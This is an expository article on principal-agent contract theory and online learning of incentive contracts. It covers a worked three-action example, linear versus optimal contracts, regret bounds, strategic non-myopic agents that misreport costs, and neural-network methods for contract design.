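# Learning incentive contracts with reinforcement learning, and how strategic agents can exploit a learning principal

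## The principal-agent problem and why learning it is hard

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on the work of another, the agent, and the two want different things. The principal collects the benefit of the work and the agent bears its cost. Examples include a shop owner and a salesperson, or a brand and the influencer who promotes it. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) adds the example of a company that hires an AI agent to run a marketing campaign and pays it for results instead of for the amount of text it produces.

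The usual remedy is a contract, a rule that fixes a payment for each outcome both sides can observe. Economists worked out the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their part in it. The classical theory assumes that the principal knows which actions the agent can take, what each action costs the agent and which outcomes it is likely to produce. A computer can then find the best contract quickly. A principal who lacks this knowledge has to offer contracts, watch the results and adjust. This is harder than ordinary trial and error because a tiny change in a contract can wipe out much of its value, and because an agent that knows the principal is learning may change its behaviour to get a better contract later.

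### The static model

In the basic model, the agent knows all n of its possible actions and chooses once, taking the action with the highest expected payoff. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. One action always costs nothing and represents making no effort. Outcome j gives the principal a reward rⱼ, so the principal's expected reward from action i is Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼrⱼ.

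The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so a contract can only set a payment tⱼ for each outcome j. The average payment under action i is Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ, so the agent earns Tᵢ − cᵢ and the principal keeps Rᵢ − Tᵢ. These add up to the surplus from the action, Rᵢ − cᵢ, which doesn't depend on the payments, so a contract can change the surplus only by changing which action the agent takes.

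Payments cannot be negative, a rule known as limited liability. A contract must also leave the agent no worse off than if it had not participated (the participation constraint, or individual rationality). Limited liability and the free action together guarantee this. The binding requirement is usually the incentive constraint, under which the action the principal wants must pay the agent at least as much, after costs, as any other. By convention, the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, because a tiny extra payment would be enough to make it prefer that action.

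So far, the only thing the principal doesn't know is what the agent did, which economists call hidden action, or moral hazard. The principal may also not know what type of agent it faces, which is called hidden type, or adverse selection. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) illustrates both with insurance. Hidden action occurs when a policyholder grows careless because the insurer will pay for the damage. An example of hidden type is people who are keener to buy health insurance because they already have a medical condition. When there are several types of agent, the principal may do better by offering a menu of contracts and letting each agent choose the one it likes best. Having several types also makes the computation much harder. The paper proves that even finding a contract, or a menu, within some fixed percentage of the best one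 is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP.

### A worked example

The survey by Dütting and colleagues illustrates much of this field with a small example. The agent chooses among three actions, and the three possible outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

| Action | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Cost to agent | Average reward | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
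| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Action 3 creates the largest surplus. A principal that could watch the agent would pay it 2 for action 3 and nothing otherwise, and would keep 4. But an outcome of 7 also comes up half the time under action 2, so the principal cannot tell from the outcome which action the agent took.

To find the best contract, the principal takes each action in turn and asks for the cheapest contract that makes the agent choose it. This is a linear program: it minimises a weighted sum of the payments, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Write a contract as (t₀, t₁, t₇), the payments for the outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7. For action 3 the program is:

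- minimise t₁/6 + 5t₇/6, the average payment
- subject to t₁/6 + 5t₇/6 − 2 ≥ t₁/2 + t₇/2 − 1, so that action 3 is at least as good for the agent as action 2
- and t₁/6 + 5t₇/6 − 2 ≥ t₀, so that it is at least as good as action 1
- with no payment below zero.

The comparison with action 2 simplifies to t₇ − t₁ ≥ 3. Paying for the outcome worth 1 would raise the payment required for the outcome worth 7, so the cheapest solution is (0, 0, 3). The average payment is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. The agent keeps 0.5 after its cost, and the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. Action 2 requires an average payment of at least 1, for example through (0, 0, 2), which leaves the principal 3. Action 1 needs no payment and earns the principal nothing. The optimal contract is therefore (0, 0, 3).

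The principal gets 3.5, which is 0.5 less than if it could observe the agent's action. That 0.5 goes to the agent because of limited liability. If negative payments were allowed, the principal could charge the agent 4 for the right to keep all the rewards. The agent would then choose action 3 and break even, and the principal would get the full 4.

The principal cannot induce every action. The program for an action has no solution when the agent could mix other actions to produce the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost, because any contract would pay the same on average for the cheaper mixture. Even when a solution exists, the contract can look odd. The contract in this example pays nothing for an outcome that the principal values, because that outcome is better evidence of action 2 than of action 3. In larger problems, the optimal contract may pay less for a better result.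 Dütting and colleagues note that the optimal contract depends on exact knowledge of the costs and probabilities and is sensitive to small errors in them.

### The jump

Suppose the principal knows only its own rewards from the table and experiments to find the right payment for an outcome of 7. The optimal payment is 3. At 2.99, the agent earns 0.495 from action 2 and about 0.492 from action 3, so it switches to action 2. The switch gains the agent about 0.003 but reduces the principal's payoff by almost a full unit.

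| Contract | Agent's choice | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 2.99) | action 2 | 0.495 | 2.505 |
| (0, 0, 3) | action 3 | 0.500 | 3.500 |
| (0, 0, 3.01) | action 3 | 0.508 | 3.492 |
| (0, 0.01, 3) | action 2 | 0.505 | 2.495 |
| (0, 0.01, 3.04) | action 3 | 0.535 | 3.465 |

When the agent switches actions, the principal's payoff drops by the difference in surplus between the two actions, here 4 − 3 = 1, because the agent is indifferent at that point and the principal bears the whole loss. Wang, Dütting and colleagues (2023) show in *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* that the principal's payoff is piecewise linear, with one piece for each action the agent might choose, and can jump where two pieces meet. They also prove that the best contract always lies on the edge of a piece, since in the interior the principal could pay a little less and get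 the same action. A small change to the contract a learner is looking for could therefore cause a sudden drop in the principal's payoff.

Standard methods handle this badly. A learner that follows the local slope lowers the payment at almost every point, because within each piece paying less increases its profit. Starting from 3.2, it lowers the payment past 3, where its profit drops, and then past 2, where its profit drops again, to zero. A learner that tests a coarse grid of payments can also miss the best one. It would earn 3 with a payment of 2 and about 2.67 with a payment of 4, but those two results don't show that it could earn 3.5 with a payment in between.

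A related problem is that an ordinary ReLU network trained to predict the principal's payoff can represent only continuous functions. It therefore smooths over the jump and makes its largest errors where the optimum lies. Wang and colleagues designed a network that gives each piece of the function its own offset, so its predicted payoff can jump too.

### Which way to err

In the example, overpaying by 0.01 for an outcome of 7 costs the principal less than 0.01, while underpaying by the same amount costs 1. Erring on the generous side still doesn't work in general, because the extra payment may reward the wrong outcome. The contract (0, 0.01, 3) pays more than the optimum, but it shrinks the gap between the last two payments to 2.99, and the agent drops to action 2.

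The principal can still raise payments safely if it gives the agent a small fraction of what it would have kept in each outcome, a method identified in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022). Under (0, 0, 3) the principal keeps 0, 1 and 4, so giving away 1% produces the contract (0, 0.01, 3.04). The agent's payoff from each action rises by 1% of the principal's old payoff from that action. Since the agent's old choice was already the best for it, it will switch only to an action that was better for the principal. The principal therefore keeps at least 99% of its old payoff of 3.5, which is the 3.465 in the table. Zhu and colleagues also showed that small departures from this direction do limited harm, so each contract has a narrow cone of safe changes around it. Changes outside the cone have no such guarantee, and with many outcomes the cone covers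 very little of the space that a learner has to search.

Paying just above the threshold of 3 is riskier for the principal when the agent makes small mistakes, whether accidental or deliberate. An ε-approximate best response is an action whose payoff to the agent is within ε of the best available. At a payment of 3 + δ, the agent prefers action 3 by only δ/3. If ε is 0.05, the principal must pay more than 3.15 to be sure of action 3, which lowers its payoff to about 3.375. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) computes the best contract for the general case, assuming the agent picks the ε-approximate best response that is worst for the principal.

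### Linear contracts

A linear contract, such as a commission or royalty, pays the agent a fixed share α of the principal's reward. The agent's payoff from action i is then αRᵢ − cᵢ, which in the example gives 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2 for the three actions. The agent switches from action 1 to action 2 at α = ¼ and from action 2 to action 3 at α = ½. The principal keeps the rest of the reward, earning ¾ × 4 = 3 at the first switch and ½ × 6 = 3 at the second. The best linear contract earns the principal 3, compared with 3.5 for the optimal contract.

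That loss can be far larger. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) shows that with n actions, the optimal contract can be worth up to n times as much as the best linear one, a worst-case result that the 2026 survey restates. The gap gets this large only when there are many actions and both rewards and costs vary widely. If the highest average reward is H times the lowest, the ratio grows only with the logarithm of H.

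With a linear contract, the principal can safely err by setting the agent's share slightly too high. Raising the share gives the agent part of what the principal would have kept, and the contract stays linear. A higher share can only move the agent to actions with an equal or higher average reward, so the principal's payoff can jump up as the share rises but never down. For example, the principal earns 2.04 at a share of 0.49 and 2.94 at 0.51. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, overshooting the best share by ε lowers the principal's payoff by at most ε. A learner can therefore test evenly spaced shares and be confident that one just above the best is nearly as good. This is the main reason linear contracts take far fewer rounds to learn than general ones.

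Linear contracts can also be justified when the principal does not know every action available to the agent. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, assumes that the principal knows some of the agent's actions, at least one of which creates a positive surplus, and that the agent may also have any other actions. Both sides are risk neutral, and the agent has limited liability. The principal assigns no probabilities to the unknown actions and judges each contract by its worst possible result. Under these assumptions, no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one.

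The reasoning starts from the only thing the principal can be sure of, that extra options never make the agent worse off. Suppose the agent receives one third of output and a known action would earn it 400. Any action it chooses instead must also earn it at least 400, and since the principal collects twice what the agent does, the principal is sure of at least 800. Under a nonlinear contract, the two payoffs are less closely linked, so an unknown action chosen to hurt the principal can lower its payoff without making the agent worse off.

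In the three-action example, the contract (0, 0, 3) gives the agent 0.5. Suppose the agent also has a free action that yields 7 slightly more than one time in six and otherwise nothing. The agent takes it because it pays a little over 0.5, and the principal's payoff falls from 3.5 to about 0.67. Under a linear contract that gives the agent a share α, Carroll's formula for the principal's guaranteed payoff is the largest value, over the known actions, of (1 − α)Rᵢ − ((1 − α)/α)cᵢ. This guarantee peaks at about 1.07, when α is about 58%. Of the two linear contracts that tied at 3, the one with a share of one half guarantees the principal 1, while the one with a share of one quarter guarantees nothing, because the agent makes zero profit under it and would lose nothing by switching to a free, unproductive action.

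This protection lowers the principal's payoff if no unknown action exists. The 58% share then earns the principal about 2.54, well below 3.5. The theorem is therefore a poor guide for a principal with reasonable information about the agent, and Carroll's case for linear contracts does not depend on taking it literally. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen quote Carroll describing the contribution as a "formalization of a robustness property of linear contracts". The theorem also applies only to a principal that chooses a single contract. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found that drawing a contract at random can give a better guarantee than any single contract, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor. Every contract in their optimal lottery is still linear.

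### Terms for repeated and multi-step problems

The principal's regret over T rounds is what the best single contract would have earned on average, minus what the principal's own sequence of contracts earned. In the example, a principal that keeps offering a payment of 2.99 builds up a regret of about 995 in a thousand rounds, while one that keeps offering 3.01 builds up about 8. A learning method succeeds if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

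The choice of benchmark for regret matters when the agent reacts to the principal's learning. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes a buyer who refuses every price above some tiny amount, regardless of what the goods are worth to it. A standard algorithm learns to charge that amount. Its regret is low because a higher price would have sold nothing to that buyer and a lower one would have brought in less, but the seller loses nearly all the revenue a truthful buyer would have paid. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what it would earn by posting the best price to a truthful buyer, and call the shortfall strategic regret. Stackelberg regret, the more general term, also uses a benchmark in which the agent best-responds.

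Many tasks run over several steps, and what happens at one step affects the next. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions in each state, and probabilities for the next state and the reward that depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) puts a small contract problem like the one above in every state. The principal's policy maps states to contracts, the agent's policy maps a state and a contract to an action, and the outcome helps to determine the next state.

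Future rewards usually count for less than present ones. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. A Q-function gives the expected discounted total reward from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. For the principal, the action is the contract it offers. Reinforcement learning methods estimate such quantities, or improve a policy directly, by trial and error instead of from a known model.

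Two solution concepts recur. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to the strategy that is best for it given that the follower will best-respond. The contract (0, 0, 3) with action 3 is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter, both strategies must remain optimal from every point that play could reach. The two can differ when there are several rounds. Suppose the example repeats ten times, and the principal, hoping to get action 3 for less money, announces that it will permanently stop paying after the first outcome worth only 1. If that outcome occurred in round four, carrying out the threat would cost the principal its profit from the remaining rounds. A principal that can bind itself may still use the threat, but subgame perfection rules it out as not credible and leaves (0, 0, 3) in every round.

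### Four kinds of agent

Most results on learning contracts assume a myopic agent, one that best-responds in each round and ignores the effect on later contracts. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a new agent arrives every round, as on a crowdsourcing site where different workers accept successive tasks. The assumption is reasonable there, since a worker who will not return has nothing to gain by misleading the principal, but it is much harder to defend when the same agent stays.

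A long-lived agent may also not know its best response and have to learn it from experience. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies such agents, mainly mean-based learners, which keep a running total of what each action would have earned so far and seldom play one whose total is far below the best. Several common algorithms behave this way. Because the totals still include earnings under old contracts, such an agent is slow to react when the terms get worse, and a principal that knows this can profit from it. The principal cannot exploit in this way the learners that also have no swap regret, meaning that they could not have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one action with another.

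A non-myopic agent understands that the principal is learning, and will accept a loss now if the effect on later rounds is worth more. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, give the agent a discount factor below 1 and let it know the principal's algorithm. The loss can be very small near the jump, where the agent is almost indifferent between two actions. Suppose the principal offers 3.01 for an outcome of 7, and the agent takes action 2 to look like an agent for which action 3 costs 2.1 instead of 2. This pretence costs it about 0.003 a round. If the principal is deceived, it raises the payment to 3.3, the least that would move such an agent to action 3, and the agent gains about 0.24 a round from then on. One round at the higher payment therefore gains the agent more than it loses in seventy rounds of pretence. For the same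 reason, an able agent may hide its ability from a principal that would respond by cutting its pay, which economists call the ratchet effect. An agent with a lower discount factor cares less about future rounds, so it will not keep up the pretence for as long.

A fully patient agent values every future round as much as the present one. Amin and colleagues proved that, in their pricing problem, no algorithm can bring a seller's strategic regret per round to zero against such a buyer. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study the outcome once the deception is complete and the principal accepts the behaviour it has seen as the full truth. If the principal cannot check costs, the agent can capture the entire surplus. In the three-action example, the agent would behave as though it could only do nothing or take action 3 at a cost of 6. The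 deceived principal pays 6 on average and breaks even, while the agent, whose real cost is 2, keeps 4. This result assumes that the principal never suspects deception and resolves a tie in the agent's favour, although feigning a cost of 5.9 would remove the tie and still leave the agent 3.9. Deng and Li show that even when the principal can verify costs, the agent can still secure at least 1/e of the surplus, about 37%.

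## Learning a contract from outcomes alone

Suppose that the agents are myopic, so that each best-responds to the contract on offer without regard to later ones. The principal knows how much each outcome is worth to it, but it doesn't know the agents' costs or abilities, or even which actions they can take. In the protocol that Zhu and colleagues use, each round has four steps:

1. A new agent arrives. Its type comes from a fixed distribution that the principal does not know.
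2. The principal posts a contract, which may depend on everything it has seen so far.
3. The agent takes its best response, out of the principal's sight.
4. The principal sees the outcome, collects the reward and makes the payment that the contract sets for that outcome.

Rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1, so a regret of 0.1 per round is a tenth of the largest possible reward. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Optimal Contracts* that without some cap on payments, no fixed number of rounds is enough to guarantee a nearly optimal contract. The best contract may pay a very large amount for some outcome, more than the principal has tried so far.

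### Contracts as slot machines

Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014) were the first to study this problem, in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, and they treated it as a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between testing machines and playing the one that looks best. A standard method is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the machine is played more, and always plays the machine with the highest score. With K machines and T plays, its regret is at most about √(KT). This rate and those below omit constants and logarithmic factors unless stated otherwise.

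If contract design is treated as a bandit problem, each possible contract is a slot machine, and there are infinitely many of them. Ho and colleagues' algorithm, AgnosticZooming, divides the space of contracts into regions and treats each region as one machine. As results come in, it splits the promising regions more finely. Its regret per round shrinks towards zero, and it does substantially better than a method with a fixed grid.

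Zhu and colleagues list several limits of this first result. It compares the principal only with the best contract on a finite list, because Ho and colleagues had no bound on how much better a contract between two listed ones might be. The list includes only contracts that never pay less for a better outcome, and the optimal contract may not have that property. The analysis also assumes first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that of any two actions, one is at least as likely as the other to reach or exceed every outcome level. The result also left open how much regret is unavoidable.

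### Linear contracts

For linear contracts, it is enough to test a grid of shares 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. Rounding the best share up to the grid loses at most ε per round, or Tε over T rounds. By the UCB bound, finding the best of the roughly 1/ε shares on the grid loses about √(T/ε). A finer grid reduces the rounding loss but leaves more shares to test. The two losses are equal when ε = T^(−1/3), which makes the regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the principal would test about 100 shares and lose about 0.01 per round.

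Zhu and colleagues proved this rate for agents of different types and for any number of actions and outcomes, even infinitely many. No algorithm can improve on it in the worst case, even in the simplest version of the problem, where the principal names a price for a task and each worker accepts or declines.

### Unrestricted contracts

A principal that can use any bounded contract has to choose m payments, one for each outcome, and the jump in its payoff makes a plain grid unreliable. Zhu and colleagues based their grid on the one change that is always safe, which is to give the agent a fraction of what the principal would have kept. Every such change moves the contract towards the one that gives the agent the entire reward, so their grid consists of rays from that contract, with evenly spaced contracts along each ray.

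The rays have to be very close together because a principal that gives away a fraction α but misses the safe direction by a sideways error r can lose an amount proportional to r/α. To keep the loss near ε with steps of size ε, the sideways error can be at most about ε². This takes about ε^(−2(m−1)) rays with 1/ε contracts on each. Balancing the rounding loss against the loss from testing, as for linear contracts, gives regret of order √m · T^(1−1/(2m+1)).

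Chen and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* that this bound exceeds T, and so guarantees nothing, unless T is exponential in the number of outcomes.

Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (September 2026) found in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that, for any fixed number of outcomes m ≥ 2, the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee is of order T^(m/(m+1)). The next table shows the loss per round after a million rounds, omitting constants and the √m factor in the older bound.

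| Outcomes | Linear contracts | All contracts, older bound | All contracts, exact rate | Rounds for a loss of 0.01 at the exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 10²² |

With two outcomes, general contracts are no harder to learn than linear ones, since only the difference between the two payments affects the agent. Each further outcome adds another difference to learn.

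The column for linear contracts measures the loss against the best linear contract, which may earn much less than the optimal contract. In the three-action example, the best linear contract earns 3 and the optimal contract 3.5, a difference of 0.07 per round when the top reward of 7 is scaled to 1. With three outcomes and a million rounds, learning a general contract loses about 0.03 per round, so the principal earns more by learning one than by using the best linear contract. With ten outcomes and the same difference, the principal would need about four trillion rounds before the loss from learning fell below 0.07 per round.

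### Searching over responses instead of payments

Ai and colleagues reach the exact rate by changing what the principal searches over. They first remove one payment from the search. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change how the agent ranks its actions, so the principal can set the lowest payment to zero and learn only the m − 1 differences. But when two actions are equally good for the agent, shifting all the payments might change which one it takes. In the proof, they also move the contract slightly, in a direction that ensures any switch favours the principal.

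The method then relies on revealed preference, the idea that an agent's choices show what it prefers. Let P(f) be the list of outcome probabilities under contract f. If the agent takes action a under contract f and action b under contract g, then a must be at least as good for it as b under f, and b at least as good as a under g. Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

(P(f) − P(g)) · (f − g) ≥ 0.

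When the payments change, probability moves on balance towards the outcomes whose payments rose. The agent's response can still jump, but in a predictable direction. In the example, raising the payment for an outcome of 7 from 2.99 to 3 increases the chance of that outcome from 1/2 to 5/6.

Ai and colleagues use this to give each contract new coordinates, z = x + Q(x), where x lists the payment differences and Q(x) the probabilities of the same m − 1 outcomes. Because payments and probabilities tend to move together, a change in one cannot cancel a change in the other. Two contracts with nearly the same z must therefore have nearly the same payments and outcome probabilities, and so earn the principal nearly the same amount. On the 0-to-1 scale, the payments 2.99 and 3 become 0.427 and 0.429, which any ordinary grid would group together. Their z-coordinates for the top outcome are 0.927 and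 1.262, far enough apart for a grid to separate them.

The principal cannot calculate z because it doesn't know the probabilities, so it lays a grid over the possible values of z and runs a separate search for each grid point. Each search starts with zero payments. On the search's n-th turn, the principal posts the current contract and records the outcome as a list X, with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. It then subtracts (x + X − z)/(n + 1) from the payment differences x and moves them back into the permitted range if they have left it. These updates lower the payments if payments plus outcomes have been above the target z on average, and raise them if they have been below it. The principal uses a UCB rule to choose which search to run in each round.

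A small error in the target causes an average loss that is at most proportional to it. The search may end up oscillating around a jump, but it spends only a small share of its rounds on the wrong side. The grid has about ε^(−(m−1)) points, far fewer than the grid of rays, and the usual balance between discretization error and exploration gives regret of order T^(m/(m+1)).

The theorem allows any number of actions and any mix of agent types. It mainly requires the principal to see which outcome occurred, not just its own profit, because each search adjusts the payments outcome by outcome. The agent must also break ties by a rule fixed in advance, but the principal does not need to know the rule.

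The constants matter in practice. With five outcomes and a million rounds, the grid has 60 points along each of four dimensions, which makes about 13 million searches. The principal doesn't have enough rounds to give each search even one, so it should not expect this algorithm to achieve the loss of 0.1 in the table.

### The lower bound and an error in its predecessor

To prove that no algorithm can beat this rate, Ai and colleagues construct a family of nearly identical problems. Each differs from a common baseline in one action, which costs the agent slightly less. Only contracts in one small region lead the agent to choose that action, and the best of them earn the principal about ε more than any contract does in the baseline. The regions don't overlap, so trying contracts in one gives the principal no information about the others. There are about ε^(−(m−1)) regions, and the principal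 needs about 1/ε² rounds in each to tell whether it is the profitable one. Searching them all therefore takes about ε^(−(m+1)) rounds, which matches the upper bound.

Zhu and colleagues had earlier given a lower bound of T^(1−1/(m+2)), which Dütting and colleagues still quote in their 2026 survey. If m is the total number of outcomes, that bound cannot be right, because the new algorithm has lower regret. Ai and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes, one of which is a miscount. The older proof uses m valuable outcomes plus a worthless one, which makes m + 1 in total. If m instead counts all the outcomes, the exponent becomes m/(m+1).

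The other mistake is more serious. The older proof lowers one action's cost by a small discount and assumes that the agent will take this action under every contract in a box-shaped region. At one corner of the box, the action falls short of a rival by the full discount on each valuable outcome, but the agent receives the discount only once. With four outcomes, three of them valuable, the total shortfall is three times the discount, so the agent prefers the rival and the rest of the calculation fails. The proof does hold for two outcomes. Ai and colleagues repaired the general case by defining each region by the total shortfall. Their exponent is the one the older argument would have given after recounting, so that argument's main conclusion, that the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, still stands.

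### Structure that speeds up learning

The hard problems in these proofs need an enormous number of actions. Bacchiocchi and colleagues showed that the principal can do better when the agent has only a few. Their algorithm, Discover-and-Cover, maps which contracts lead to which action. Since the principal cannot see actions, it posts the same contract many times and estimates the outcome probabilities. When two contracts lead to nearly the same probabilities, the algorithm treats the agent's responses to them as one action. To find the border between two actions, the principal starts with a contract on each side and repeatedly halves the distance between them by testing the midpoint. The mapping restarts whenever the algorithm discovers a new action or finds that two it had treated as different are alike, which can happen at most 2n times with n actions.

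Once the map is complete, the principal solves a linear program in each region and keeps the best contract. Because the map is only approximate, the principal then moves this contract slightly towards its own rewards, which is again the safe direction. Finding a contract within ρ of the best takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ρ⁴, and the resulting regret is of order mⁿ · T^(4/5), times a polynomial in m, n and the payment cap. The exponent is lower than the exact general one only when there are more than four outcomes. The factor mⁿ can also be large. With three actions and ten outcomes it equals 1,000, so the bound doesn't fall below T until T exceeds 10¹⁵.

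Chen and colleagues looked for assumptions under which the exponent would not depend on the number of outcomes. First-order stochastic dominance and diminishing returns to effort are together enough. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) gives the resulting rate as m^(11/21) · T^(20/21). This is slow, and its exponent is lower than m/(m+1) only when there are more than 20 outcomes. However, the number of rounds needed for an informative bound grows polynomially in m instead of exponentially. T must exceed m¹¹, which is still 100 billion rounds for ten outcomes.

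Poiani and colleagues study an agent with two actions, working hard or doing the minimum. In one example, a contractor training a classifier can either annotate the data carefully or use a cheap standard procedure. The principal knows the outcome probabilities and basic cost of each action, but not the agent's type θ, a single number that scales those costs.

The agent then works hard if θ is below a threshold proportional to the gap between the average payments for the two actions. Because only this gap matters, the principal can search along a line of possible thresholds, using the cheapest contract for each, however many outcomes there are. The cost of that contract can change sharply along the line, so the principal has to space the thresholds it tests unevenly. The regret is of order T^(2/3), even if an adversary picks the sequence of types. If every agent has the same θ, the principal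 can find it by a noisy binary search and then offer a contract with a small safety margin, which reduces the regret to order √T. Over a million rounds, these rates give losses of about 0.01 and 0.001 per round. The principal learns this fast partly because it knows the outcome probabilities in advance, whereas Discover-and-Cover has to estimate them.

Better feedback also greatly reduces regret. Poiani and colleagues cite earlier work on a principal that learns each agent's type after committing to a contract. Its regret over all bounded contracts is about √(mT). With m = 10 outcomes and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that is 0.003 per round, compared with 0.28 for a principal that sees only outcomes. They also cite a result that, for linear contracts, total regret is at most of order log log T if the principal observes its exact expected payoff instead of one random outcome. This bound hardly grows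 with T.

A pilot study can provide this information. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (Høgsgaard, 2026) gives the example of a music platform that tests several royalty rates on a sample of musicians before choosing one for everybody. The paper assumes that the principal can calculate how any linear contract would have performed, on average, with the sampled agents. The principal then picks the contract with the best average. About ln(1/δ)/ε² sampled agents are enough for that contract to be within ε of the best linear one with probability 1 − δ, regardless of the number of actions or outcomes.

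Høgsgaard's proof uses the fact that a higher share never reduces the agent's average output, which limits how erratic the principal's payoff can be despite its jumps. The same number of samples ensures that the estimate for every linear contract is accurate, so the principal can also compare any two. A principal that tests one share per round needs about 1/ε³ rounds to bring its average loss down to ε, because each round provides information only about the share on offer. For ε = 0.01, that is about a million rounds, compared with roughly ten thousand samples. These figures leave out constant factors, which are large in the theorem. It requires 6,912 · ln(4/δ)/ε² samples, or about three million for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, though Høgsgaard did not try to reduce the constants.

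### Fitting contracts with neural networks

All these guarantees have to hold for the worst possible problem. Wang and colleagues instead tested their discontinuous network on randomly generated problems, some with far more outcomes than the general theory can handle.

The main part of the network consists of ReLU units, each of which is either on or off for a given contract. Contracts that produce the same pattern of on and off units form one piece, and within a piece this part of the network is linear. A second, smaller network takes the pattern and produces the offset for that piece. Wang and colleagues train both parts together on random contracts, each labelled with the principal's expected payoff, by minimising the squared prediction error.

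The trained network predicts the payoff of any contract, but the principal must still find the contract with the highest predicted payoff. Within a piece this is a linear program, so one approach is to solve each piece's program and keep the best answer. A network with 32 hidden units could in principle have more than four billion patterns, so for larger networks Wang and colleagues solve only for patterns that appear in a random sample of contracts. They also tried a faster method that follows the slope inside each piece, with a penalty for approaching the edge. It took 50–90% less time but found contracts about 8% worse.

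The main tests had 25, 50 or 100 outcomes, between 4 and 256 actions, and 50,000 training contracts. The discontinuous network's contracts earned about 28% more than those from an ordinary ReLU network of the same size, and about 24% more than the best training contract. On problems with more than 1,000 outcomes, the discontinuous network found contracts worth at least 1.7 times as much as the best training contract, while the ReLU network chose contracts worth much less than it. In most problems, the discontinuous network also placed more than 80% of the borders between actions correctly, and it earned more where it placed them more accurately.

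These results don't contradict the lower bounds. In random problems, the best contract is unlikely to be hidden in one tiny region, as it is in the problems used in the proofs. The training data also contained exact expected payoffs, which a principal that sees one outcome per round would have to estimate. Estimating a contract's payoff to within roughly 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale would take 100 rounds, so 50,000 contracts would take five million. Most of those rounds would go to poor contracts, and the experiments don't include the resulting losses.

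*Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) applies neural networks to contracts for several agents at once. In its example, a father wants his two children to put up a Christmas tree. He can see whether the tree is standing but not who helped, and each child's best choice depends on what the other does. The principal knows all the costs and outcome probabilities here, so the difficulty is computing good contracts, not discovering how agents behave.

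Thoma and colleagues assume that the agents reach a correlated equilibrium, in which each agent receives a recommended action based on a common signal and no agent gains by doing something else. They also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which an agent must decide whether to follow the recommendation before seeing it. Because a game can have many equilibria of either kind, they select one in a way that makes it change smoothly with the payments. They relax the equilibrium condition so that an agent may gain up to 0.01 by deviating, then choose the most random equilibrium that meets it.

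The system joins two networks. A mechanism generator reads the description of a problem and produces a contract for each agent. An equilibrium block, which Thoma and colleagues train beforehand and leave unchanged, predicts how the agents will respond. Because the block is differentiable, they can calculate how a small change in the generator's weights would affect the principal's payoff, and adjust the weights accordingly. Reordering the agents, actions or outcomes in the input reorders the output in the same way, and the number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the problem. A single generator can therefore handle every size from two to sixteen actions per agent.

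Thoma and colleagues tested it on random problems with two agents and 2 to 10 outcomes, each worth between −5 and 5 to the principal. The table shows the average gain over offering no contract and, in brackets, the share of problems in which the contract did no harm. They measured the gain once with the block's predictions and once with equilibria from a conventional solver.

| Type of equilibrium | Gain using the block's predictions | Gain using the solver |
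|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) |
| Coarse correlated | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) |

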